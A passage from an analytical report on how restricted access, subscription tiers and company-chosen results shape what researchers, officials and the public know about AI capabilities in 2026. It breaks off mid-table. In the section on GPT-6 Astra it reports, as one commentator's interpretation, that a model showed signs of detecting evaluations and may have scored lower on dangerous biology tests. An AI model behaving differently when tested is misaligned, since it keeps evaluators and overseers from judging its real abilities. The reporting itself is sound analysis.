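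NPR, the American broadcaster, was one of the EBU's 22 participants, and its own test in August 2026 had a much more favourable result. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. On average, chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They did better than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

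Rejecting a false claim is a different task from giving a well-sourced account of the news, so the two tests don't show that chatbots' failure rate fell from 45% to 25%. An answer could pass NPR's test and still have a significant issue by the EBU's standards. Measuring progress would require the same questions, the same rating rules and a record of the versions used.

### Reporting standards and funded access

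Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist for papers that test AI, called VERSIO-AI. It has 13 items, including the test date, the prompts and the use of tools. They suggest that journals reject any paper without peer review if it leaves out one of three core items:

- the exact version of the model
- whether the paper is about the best available AI, a widely used product or a particular tier, which must match the model tested
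- whether reasoning was on, if the model has a reasoning mode

The researchers estimate that a paper needs about two sentences to state which model it tested and what its results apply to. For example, it might say, "We tested GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning off. Our results apply to small, inexpensive models and not to the best AI available in 2026." The checklist is still a draft, open for comments. Its separate specification has a different rejection rule, based on the model version and the test date, and the researchers haven't yet reconciled the two.

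Standards like this work only if journals enforce them. Under CONSORT-AI, an existing guideline for medical trials, researchers should report which version of the algorithm they used. Yet Bin Tareaf and colleagues found a version or similar detail in only half of the randomised trials that named a model. They searched only titles and abstracts, so some trials may give the version in the full text. Across all study designs, the share of studies that gave such details rose from 38% in 2023 to 74% in 2026. Their audit also cites Ko and colleagues, who studied 159 papers in leading medical journals and found that 97% gave the version but only 51% gave the date of the test.

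More detail in the methods section would help other researchers, but the doctor in the hypothetical example may not see it, because she read only the abstract and a headline. To inform her, the abstract and any press release would have to include the model's name and tier.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose that funders pay for researchers' access to better models, since better reporting doesn't provide it. They warn that otherwise a few well-funded laboratories with close ties to industry could do most of the research on frontier models, while independent academics test whatever is free. They don't estimate how much funding would narrow the gap.

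It would probably help most with expensive tests, such as those that run agents for hours or use long reasoning on every question. Simple question-and-answer studies cost far less. Even with GPT-6 Astra, a thousand answers of a thousand tokens each cost only about $50 in autumn 2026. Many research groups could afford that, so price alone is unlikely to explain why such studies still use old models.

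Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that researchers running clinical trials either choose the newest model when they register the trial or design the trial so that they can replace the model along the way. Replacing the model keeps the trial up to date but makes it harder to tell which model produced the result.

News organisations could put the same questions to the free and paid versions of each assistant and publish both sets of results. Audiences would then know how reliable their own version is and how much better the paid one does.

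## Judging models the public cannot try

The public could not try some of the most discussed models of 2026, because their makers gave them only to approved organisations or kept them in-house. Someone who doubts a claim about a paid model can usually buy a month's subscription and test it, but for these models outsiders had to rely on up to four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
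|---|---|---|
| The developer's own account | What the company saw, including things nobody else could test | Which failures the company left out |
| Tests by outside bodies with access | How the model does on tasks the company didn't choose | Other abilities, and whether the released version will be the same |
| Statements by selected partners | Whether the model helped with real work | How much an older model would have helped |
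| Outputs that anyone can check | That the system produced at least this correct result | How often it fails, and how much help it had |

Unlike most evidence about a model, an output such as a proof can be judged without trusting the company that published it. But a company could try thousands of problems and publish only the ones its model solved, so correct outputs are weak evidence of reliability.

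### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, that joined the company's effort to secure important software. About 50 partners had access to the model at first. Anthropic said it believed the model's abilities "could reshape cybersecurity".

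Some observers accepted this almost at once. Carvão's *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (2026) called the project a "consequential cybersecurity breakthrough" one day after the announcement, but attributed the figure of thousands of discovered flaws to Anthropic. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) went further and called Mythos a "fundamentally new model class". AWS was one of the project's partners, and the post was also a product announcement, since Bedrock is AWS's service for running AI models.

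An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Against credulous AI hype*, argues that people should read the documents released with a new model as advertising for customers and investors, though it doesn't claim that everything in them is false. It criticizes commentators for restating Anthropic's claims about Mythos with little analysis of their own. This is a problem for readers because ten articles that repeat one company's claim can look like ten pieces of evidence.

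METR had access to Mythos and tested it. In May it reported that the model could complete software tasks that take people at least 16 hours, with a 50% success rate. ClawdBytes' *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026) describes forecasters worrying that the model had "broken" the measurement. METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the result gave only a rough minimum for the model's ability.

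Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, called the panic misplaced. According to PulseAugur's *Gary Marcus*, an automated summary of his post, he argued that 50% is a low bar and that the gains may come from symbolic tools (programs that follow explicit rules) rather than larger models. He also argued that success at software tasks doesn't imply broad human abilities.

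He is right that a model that fails half the time can't do important work unsupervised. But when success is easy to recognise, the user can try again. If attempts were independent, at least one in five would succeed 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). The real figure is probably lower, since a model may keep failing at a task for the same reason. The point about tools concerns why AI improved, which matters little to someone who wants to know what it can do. His objection about software is stronger, because METR's chart is poor evidence about other fields, such as law or medicine.

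By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. The total supports the claim that Mythos is good at finding flaws in real software. However, it comes from Anthropic and doesn't show how many flaws the same teams would have found with the same effort and an older model.

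A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to mythos.one, a personal wiki about these models, it uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the restricted successor to Mythos Preview. Epoch AI scores Fable 5 at 162, about the same as GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI had released in April. The underlying model therefore does not seem to be in a fundamentally new class on general ability.

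But general ability wasn't why Anthropic had restricted Mythos. Fable 5 passes high-risk security questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A subscriber who asked Fable 5 such a question to check Anthropic's April claims would have been testing Opus, perhaps without knowing it.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published some of Astra's results before releasing the model. By 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had presented solutions to ten problems. OpenAI said the main question in each had seen no progress for at least a decade. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi concluded that Astra could do real mathematics, but that it was unclear how big a jump this was from models already on sale. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't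 said how many problems it had tried without success.

Outsiders could still check the proofs because OpenAI supplied versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the company noze, reports that the ten main files contained none of the usual shortcuts, such as placeholders that let an unproved step through. The main weakness of such checks, the post explains, is that Lean confirms only that the proof establishes the statement in the code. A person has to confirm that this statement is the famous conjecture and not a similar, easier one.

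On 3 September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* called the model the world's "most intelligent and aligned" and reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, also got that score, but only with a set-up that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up that the foundation uses to compare companies. Someone who saw only OpenAI's announcement would have overestimated Astra's lead over its rivals.

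Paying customers could try Astra within days, but Axios reported that OpenAI would limit its strongest computer security abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI reported in its announcement that Astra scored 100% on a security test called ExploitBench. Ordinary customers had no good way to check this, because the public version refuses advanced security requests. A user could easily mistake these refusals, which reflect OpenAI's policy, for a lack of ability.

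Outside testers help here, but their results don't always agree. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and planned to offer a version that refuses fewer security requests only to an even smaller group. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, placed the model at the frontier for computer security, while the company Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. Both can be right, because a model can be among the best without being better than its predecessor. The biology results are harder to reconcile. OpenAI's main tests showed little progress, but Sequitur Research found large improvements.

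Even a careful test can underestimate a model that behaves differently when tested. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting evaluations than its predecessor did. thezvi suspects this lowered some of its scores on dangerous biological tasks, but that is his interpretation of mixed results.

### OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model

On 8 September, five days after Astra's release, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI described the model as "significantly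 more capable than GPT-6 Astra".

Among the early headlines, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved, while Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, focused on the missing evidence. That objection soon stopped applying, since OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), dated the same day, links to both a written proof and a Lean version.

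*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its agents found the proof in about 88 hours and that GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to write and verify the Lean version. But Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on related problems for almost a year and had put their drafts into OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had used the drafts. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the work before it was published. The dispute is mainly about credit, but it also affects how impressive the result is, because a model that built on someone else's unpublished idea would have done less by itself.

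Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that the Clay institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled". OpenAI's proof relies on an outside force acting on the fluid, which Clay's rules allow, and doesn't solve the version without such a force. On 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI said its models may have found two different proofs. So Quanta's headline has held up fairly well, but for a month, anyone who relied on the Lean check when reading the paper was probably relying on a check of a different argument.

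### 722 manuscripts

Also on 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger set of results from the same model. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* counted 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, roughly one group for every eleven problems. This ratio isn't quite a success rate, because it excludes any correct results that OpenAI thought too minor to publish, but it is more informative than the August announcement, which gave no number of attempts.

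The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but experts had only had a day to read the papers, so the true share with errors could be much higher. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the work to be correct or fixable, with some errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly worried about the results without Lean proofs.

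Other mathematicians reacted very differently to the same files. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began a new era for mathematics. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said some of the texts were so badly written that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. These opinions are compatible, since a proof can be both correct and almost unreadable. They matter for public judgement because, in practice, only a few specialists with a lot of time can check the proofs.

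Public AI models may not be much help to non-experts trying to judge these results. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results. Sol's reply called it "a serious hallucination" that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. A non-expert can't tell whether Sol was right or was too weak to follow the argument.

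OpenAI released even less for a second Millennium problem. On 26 October it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five outside physicists but didn't publish it. On 10 November the committee accepted the result, which covers only half of the official problem. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicists had checked that about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem, and they published the code. They also said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. It was reasonable to suspend judgement in October, but the evidence so far favours OpenAI's claim.

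OpenAI may also have missed some of what its models can do. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, found an unannounced result inside a long OpenAI preprint from 24 November. Researchers had not confirmed the result by early December, but if correct, it would answer a question about the limits of computer circuits, open since the early 1970s. The model had used the result as a step towards something else, and Zamir says it's unclear whether anyone at OpenAI noticed its importance.

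### Hidden progress or untested claims?

One interpretation of these cases is that restricted access hides real progress. In late November the mathematics model was still unavailable to the public, nearly three months after it had solved a problem that had been open for about 90 years. Someone who judged AI only by the models on sale would have underestimated it, even with the most expensive plan. Companies can also have good reasons to delay a release. If Mythos finds flaws as well as its partners' results suggest, it makes sense to give those partners time to fix their software first.

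The opposing interpretation is that restrictions protect exaggerated claims from testing. Companies choose which results to publish, and impressive results help them raise money. Information Age notes that OpenAI was planning a stock market launch at a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion. Mathematicians who met at the Royal Society in London in late October complained that the labs' secrecy could create an illusion of progress. According to International Business Times Australia, OpenAI didn't publish the prompts for its 722 manuscripts, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the model received.

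Such doubts have precedents. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* recalls that the released version of o3 did worse on an earlier ARC test than the preview had. People who had judged o3 by the preview's score therefore expected a better model than they got. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, OpenAI first claimed in February 2026 that an internal model had probably solved six of the ten problems in First Proof, a challenge set by leading mathematicians, and then lowered the number to five.

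People also exaggerate the abilities of models that the public can use. In October 2025, two months after GPT-5's public release, The Decoder reported that an OpenAI manager had claimed in a post that the model had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He deleted the post after critics, including the head of Google DeepMind, objected.

The two interpretations conflict less than they seem to, because they are mostly about different things. The mathematical results are strong evidence that OpenAI has a model that can solve some very hard problems, but much weaker evidence about how reliably it does so or whether it would be equally good at other work, such as planning a hospital's budget. The sceptics' doubts about reliability and breadth are reasonable, but they don't show that the progress isn't real.

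First Proof suggests a way to get better evidence without releasing a model. Outside experts chose ten unpublished problems and gave the AI systems a week, so everyone knew the number of attempts in advance. OpenAI's final claim of five out of ten is less spectacular than solving a Millennium problem, but more useful for estimating how often the model succeeds. The same approach could work for security. Experts could secretly plant flaws in software and count how many the model finds.

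### How long the public waits

The announcements in these cases show a date by which each model must already have existed, but not when staff first used it, so each wait is a minimum. The last two columns convert the wait into ECI points, first at the pace of models without reasoning (6 points a year) and then at the recent pace (14 points a year).

| Model | Existed by | Public release | Minimum wait | Points at 6 a year | Points at 14 a year |
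|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 21 January 2025 | April 2025 | 70 days | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026, as Fable 5 | 63 days | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 August 2026 | 4 September 2026 | 34 days | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | 1 September 2026 | none by 29 November | 89 days | 1.5 | 3.4 |

The date for o3 comes from Meyer (2025), *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, an article about the benchmark on which OpenAI had reported a record score. The length of the wait for Mythos is the least exact, because Fable 5 was a later version and still doesn't offer the restricted security abilities.

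Most of these differences are small, and some are within the uncertainty of the scores. But people miss more progress during the same wait when models improve faster. By a rough conversion, every 5 points doubles the length of task a model can complete. At 6 points a year, models can complete tasks about 1.2 times as long after 89 days. At 14 points a year, the figure is 1.6 times. It would be 2.6 times if the whole industry sped up to 28 points a year, about the doubling that METR found at Anthropic on well-specified tasks. These rates are averages, and progress can also come in jumps. OpenAI, for example, described its mathematics model as a "step change".

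Checking takes time as well. Hansen's team published its finding about the Navier–Stokes proof four weeks after OpenAI's announcement, and the physicists needed 15 days for Yang–Mills. The Clay Institute won't consider a solution for its prize until it has been in print for at least two years. At 14 points a year, the best models would gain 28 points in that time, more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

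## What policymakers see of current AI

Officials learn about AI from the assistants they use at work, company briefings, government testing institutes, academic studies, the press and their constituents. These sources can show them very different systems. Many published studies test old models, most constituents who use ChatGPT have the free version, and a company briefing may describe a model that almost nobody can use.

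In spring 2026, different parts of the US government were dealing with both old and new AI models. In March, the State Department moved its internal chatbot to a model almost a year old. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell held an emergency meeting with the heads of major banks to warn them about the new model, according to ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* (2026).

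### Assistants in Congress

In May 2023, Sam Altman told Congress that people and institutions needed first-hand experience of AI to adjust to it. A month later the House of Representatives approved ChatGPT Plus for limited use, according to testimony by Clocker (2024). Plus gave the few staff who got it access to GPT-4, the best public model at the time.

The House then became more cautious and banned Microsoft's Copilot in 2024, but it reversed that decision in September 2025, as Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025) reported. By March 2026, House staff could use Copilot, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, according to The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*.

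That month the Senate approved three assistants. 404 Media's *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot* reproduces the announcement, which offered every employee Copilot Chat and a free licence for either Gemini Chat or ChatGPT Enterprise. The announcement didn't name any models, and on ChatGPT Enterprise the administrators decide which ones staff can use. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far the models Senate staff use are from the best publicly available ones.

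Senate staff still couldn't use agents such as Claude Code in September, according to *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned* (Chen, 2026), which relied on an NPR report. Senate policy prohibits tools that can open email or internal drives on their own. That is a reasonable security rule, but it may affect what staff believe about AI more than the choice of chatbot does. If Karpathy is right that AI has improved fastest at technical work, someone who has only seen ChatGPT draft talking points has missed much of the progress.

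Staff have also tried AI tools that aren't on the approved lists. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna had pasted an answer from Claude, with its time stamp, into the public record of a defence bill. Luna said many staff used ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, and she preferred Grok, which wasn't among the four tools in the March report.

Members of Congress often rely on staff to brief them about new technology (VTDigger, 2026), so a senator's idea of AI may come from whichever tool an aide uses. Senator Bernie Sanders tried Claude himself and released a video in which he asked it about data privacy, data centres and politics. He argued that people need a sense of the technology to understand what they are talking about. But a conversation like this mostly shows how well Claude talks, and he couldn't learn from it whether the best models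 can find flaws in a bank's software.

### Assistants in US agencies

Agencies have sometimes used models far behind those available to the public. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The State Department then switched StateChat, its internal chatbot, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-4.1, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026). GPT-4.1 is about 18 points below GPT-5.2 on Epoch's index, and GPT-5.2 had come out the previous December.

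The new model's training data was also older. Defense One's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic* (2026) reports that it ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than the Claude version's. OpenAI released its first reasoning model four months after the new model's cutoff. A diplomat who asked StateChat about the state of AI could therefore have got an answer that left out most of the recent progress, unless the chatbot could draw on newer documents.

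Security rules cause delays too. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Microsoft gave it to commercial Copilot subscribers straight away. A week later, Carlson (2025) wrote in *New AI capabilities available for Government environments* that Microsoft was working to bring it to government customers "in the coming months". By April 2026, the government version of Copilot ran GPT-5.1 for chat and GPT-5 for reasoning, according to *Continuing our momentum* (Jones, 2026).

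The table compares some official tools with the public frontier, represented by GPT-5 for November 2025 and GPT-5.2 for spring 2026. Better models may have been available, so the later gaps are minimums.

| Users | Date | Model | ECI points behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| US House | June 2023 | GPT-4, through ChatGPT Plus | 0 |
| European Ombudsman | November 2025 | GPT-4o | 21 |
| US State Department | March 2026 | GPT-4.1 | about 18 |
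| US agencies with Microsoft's Copilot | April 2026 | GPT-5, for reasoning | about 6 |

The wait can also be short. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that agencies could use the GPT-5.6 models through ChatGPT Enterprise by 4 August 2026. OpenAI had released the models to the public less than four weeks earlier.

### Assistants in London and Brussels

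The UK's Department for Business and Trade gives officials, ministers and special advisers Microsoft Copilot and an internal tool called DBT Assist. It doesn't routinely permit consumer chatbots, according to a June 2026 parliamentary answer (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Business and Trade*, 2026). Government programmers have had a wider choice of tools. CDDO (2026), the UK government's central digital office, announced licences of up to six months for Claude, GitHub Copilot and others. These programmers may therefore have seen more of AI's recent progress than the people who write the government's AI policy.

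David Black says in Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* that many civil servants use ChatGPT on their own phones. In June 2026, those who didn't pay for it were using models far behind the best ones available to the public.

A weaker assistant can still make a good impression. Computer Weekly describes a trial in which 20,000 British civil servants used tools such as Copilot for drafting and summarising. The results, from June 2025, suggested that AI could save each of them almost two weeks a year. The trial ended before GPT-5 came out, so the government's enthusiasm didn't depend on the strongest models of the past year.

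The European Commission launched its own assistant, GPT@EC, in October 2024 with a choice of several models. Other EU bodies also use it, but they don't always have the same choice. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, began a pilot in late 2025 with GPT-4o as the only model (European Ombudsman, *Use of the GPT@EC from the European Commission in the EO Office*, 2025). OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's free default in August, so an official could use a better model at home with a free account than at work, at least for the first few messages.

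By May 2026, staff at the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) could choose between models from OpenAI, Mistral and other sources for policy and enforcement work. Its privacy notice lists the suppliers but not the model versions (EDPS, 2026). TechRadar's *‘Parliament has not been immune to AI slop’* reports that the European Parliament is planning a platform with models from four companies, partly because low-quality AI text has become a problem there.

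These records show which tools officials had, but not what they concluded from them. No survey seems to have covered both which AI tools officials use and what they think the best AI can do.

### What government testers see

A few officials see models before the public does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release for dangerous abilities and weaknesses in their safeguards, and publishes some of its results. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI called it the most capable model in the world on individual computer security tasks. The model could also complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

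AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2026 the US government went beyond testing and began to decide who could use some models. Trump signed an executive order introducing a 30-day review period. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that in June the government had Anthropic restrict Claude Fable 5, which was already on public sale, and that Anthropic restored it worldwide on 1 July after the government lifted the restrictions.

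OpenAI announced on 26 June that it was limiting access to its next model at the administration's request, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* explains that this gave the government time to assess GPT-5.6 before its public release on 9 July. Some US officials could therefore study the model for about two weeks before ordinary subscribers could try it.

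Policymakers' view was probably detailed but narrow, because the access restrictions mainly concerned computer security. An official who reads that a model can break into a company's network learns a lot about one danger, but little about whether it could process benefit claims reliably.

Testing before release can also miss models that a company uses internally. In Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the policy analyst Dave Kasten says that Anthropic's staff had Mythos about a month before the US government knew of it. The small improvement that models make in an average month is a poor guide to Mythos, which was important because of one ability.

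### Europe's requests for Mythos

Governments without a testing arrangement depended on Anthropic to invite them. In April 2026, Politico contacted eight European national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's said it was talking to Anthropic about Mythos. The German agency hadn't been able to test the model, but AISI already had, according to Shopifreaks' *European regulators were largely left out of Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026). Germany's central bank publicly urged the EU to demand access.

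Economic Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis said Anthropic had briefed the European Commission on technical details of the Mythos model's abilities and risks, Banking Exchange reported. The Commission still wanted the model itself, and in late May its officials arranged to visit San Francisco to ask for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

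On 1 June, Bloomberg Government reported that Anthropic would let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, join Project Glasswing. A month later, after a US export ban, the Commission said the invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). The EU therefore needed both Anthropic and the US government to cooperate.

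Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the AI Office had over 40 people working on AI safety, most with technical backgrounds, so a shortage of staff doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle.

The lack of access doesn't seem to have made European officials complacent. The European Central Bank convened banks to discuss the risks, even though it hadn't had a briefing like the Bank of England's. Officials without access to the model may have worried more, because they couldn't check how much of the danger was real or what it meant for their own systems.

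### David Sacks after GPT-5

The best-known example of a policymaker allegedly misled by a disappointing model is David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, he wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He meant predictions of a fast takeoff, in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its competitors behind and soon becomes superintelligent.

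Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces his post. He gave several reasons:

- The leading models had similar benchmark scores, and companies kept overtaking each other, which he thought a rapid takeoff should have made impossible.
- Models were specialising in areas such as coding and mathematics, with no single model pulling ahead at everything.
- Open models offered 80% to 90% of the capability at 10% to 20% of the cost.
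- AI still needed people to set its goals, write detailed prompts and check its work, so he called predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.)

Sacks praised "strong improvement" in quality and price, and didn't claim that progress had stopped. He also warned that the situation could change. His post doesn't mention GPT-5 by name or describe his own use of any chatbot.

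A week after the launch, Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* warned that the biggest effect might be people like Sacks "having a false sense of security". The newsletter argued that OpenAI had led people to expect a much larger model with each new GPT number, but had given the name GPT-5 to a refinement. The broken router and tight usage limits made it look worse. GPT-5 was still on METR's existing trend of rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI could complete. Transformer predicted that policymakers would pick up the story of a slowdown, but offered no evidence that Sacks had formed his view by using a weak model.

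Access to weaker versions probably explains little of his view. His main evidence was that the best public models were similar, which anyone could look up. Premium subscribers would also have seen a smaller improvement from GPT-5 than free users did, because they already had o3-pro, which scored only about 3 points lower.

Sacks's point about prompting and checking sounds more like a lesson from using AI, but METR's trial with experienced programmers, published a month earlier, had found much the same problem with some of the best models of early 2025. The models that might have changed his mind were inside the laboratories. Altman said that week that OpenAI could release much smarter models, and an unreleased OpenAI system won a gold medal in an international programming competition for school students. Both facts were public, so Sacks didn't need special access to know them.

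The stronger objection to his argument is that if companies are still overtaking each other, this shows only that a rapid takeoff hasn't happened yet. It could still happen once AI can do most AI research, and even complete knowledge of every model in August 2025 couldn't have settled whether it would.

Marginal Revolution's author was "quite pleased with GPT-5" and still agreed with Sacks, so people could reach this conclusion without being disappointed by the model. Prior views are a simpler explanation, since the administration had already set out a policy of light regulation in July, when Trump called for a national framework that would override state AI laws.

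### US policy after Sacks's post

The government's next actions are weak evidence that GPT-5 changed its policy. That August, Trump agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Someone who expected a fast takeoff would probably have been more reluctant to allow the sales. But Transformer reported that White House technology staff apparently hadn't vetted the revenue-sharing plan, so it is hard to attribute the decision to their beliefs about GPT-5.

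If GPT-5 created a false sense of security, not all politicians shared it. Within two months of its release, California's governor signed SB 53, a law on frontier AI safety, and Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill on evaluating AI risks, according to Transformer's *OpenAI's descent into slop*.

The White House changed direction on AI in 2026, after Mythos. Dean Ball, who worked there until August 2025, called Trump's executive order "a significant loss for the Sacks/accelerationist wing". Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race* reported that by August 2026 the White House planned to extend its framework to open-weight models that could match Mythos at hacking. Most officials had never used Mythos, so wider personal access is unlikely to explain the shift.

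### Demonstrations and closed briefings

One proposed remedy is to let officials experience AI's abilities directly. The organisation CivAI builds interactive demonstrations of deepfakes, phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords) and other risks to familiarise state and local officials with them. A demonstration can also show officials how to get good results from a model, which a subscription alone does not.

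No published study seems to have tested whether these demonstrations make officials' beliefs more accurate. They could lead officials to overestimate AI, because the organisers choose examples that work and officials may not ask how often the systems fail. A fairer session would let officials bring their own tasks and compare the free and paid versions side by side. Even then, groups outside the laboratories can usually show only public models.

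Briefings can cover restricted models, and the Mythos case suggests that they can have a large effect. The Straits Times' *US government works to give agencies use of Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI* reports that Anthropic briefed senior US officials on the model's abilities in both attack and defence before the limited release. A week after the announcement, the White House budget office told departments that it was preparing safeguards so that they could use the model. The administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic at the time and had little reason to take the company's word, which makes the reaction more impressive, though officials may also have had evidence of their own.

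The weakness of briefings is that the company decides who hears what. Anthropic briefed the Bank of England but not the European Central Bank. Its rivals can also use access to win favour. In May, while Anthropic was still holding back, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its latest model and the Commission praised OpenAI's "transparency", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes competitors trying to position themselves as alternatives. A regulator that has to ask a company for access may hesitate to criticise it.

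### Disclosure duties and embedded evaluators

A legal duty to disclose capabilities would make officials less dependent on companies' goodwill, but its value depends on when it applies. A duty that began only at a model's release wouldn't have required Anthropic to tell the US government about Mythos during the month when only its own staff had the model. Starting the duty at internal use would cover that period, but the company would still usually run the tests and describe the results. Government testers would need the right to repeat at least some of those tests.

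In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could see internal models, failed experiments and how staff use AI, which a test of a finished model can't show.

METR's assessment of Anthropic that autumn is the best available guide to what such access might achieve. The response to it suggests that an outside organisation can persuade people a company can't. But because of Anthropic's redactions, readers still had to take much of it on trust.

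Evaluators who need a company's permission to return also have a reason to avoid upsetting it, even if the company never pressures them. They may come to share the views of the staff they work with every day. Governments could reduce both problems by paying the evaluators, guaranteeing their access by law, and having a second team check their conclusions.

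## When the public reacts to new capabilities

If people judge AI mainly by the models they use, the public should react to a new capability when many people get access to it, which may be long after a laboratory built it. Tiers would then delay public reactions. They would also bunch them, because a free user who misses several new models gets all of their improvements at once. The size of the improvement a person sees is

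step = ECI score of the new model − ECI score of the model the person used before

If this hypothesis is right, reactions should begin around the date of free access, and larger steps should cause stronger reactions. The table gives the dates for four well-known episodes. For GPT-5, the first two dates are for o3, which was nearly as good.

| Episode | Capability existed by | First outside access | Free access | Main reaction |
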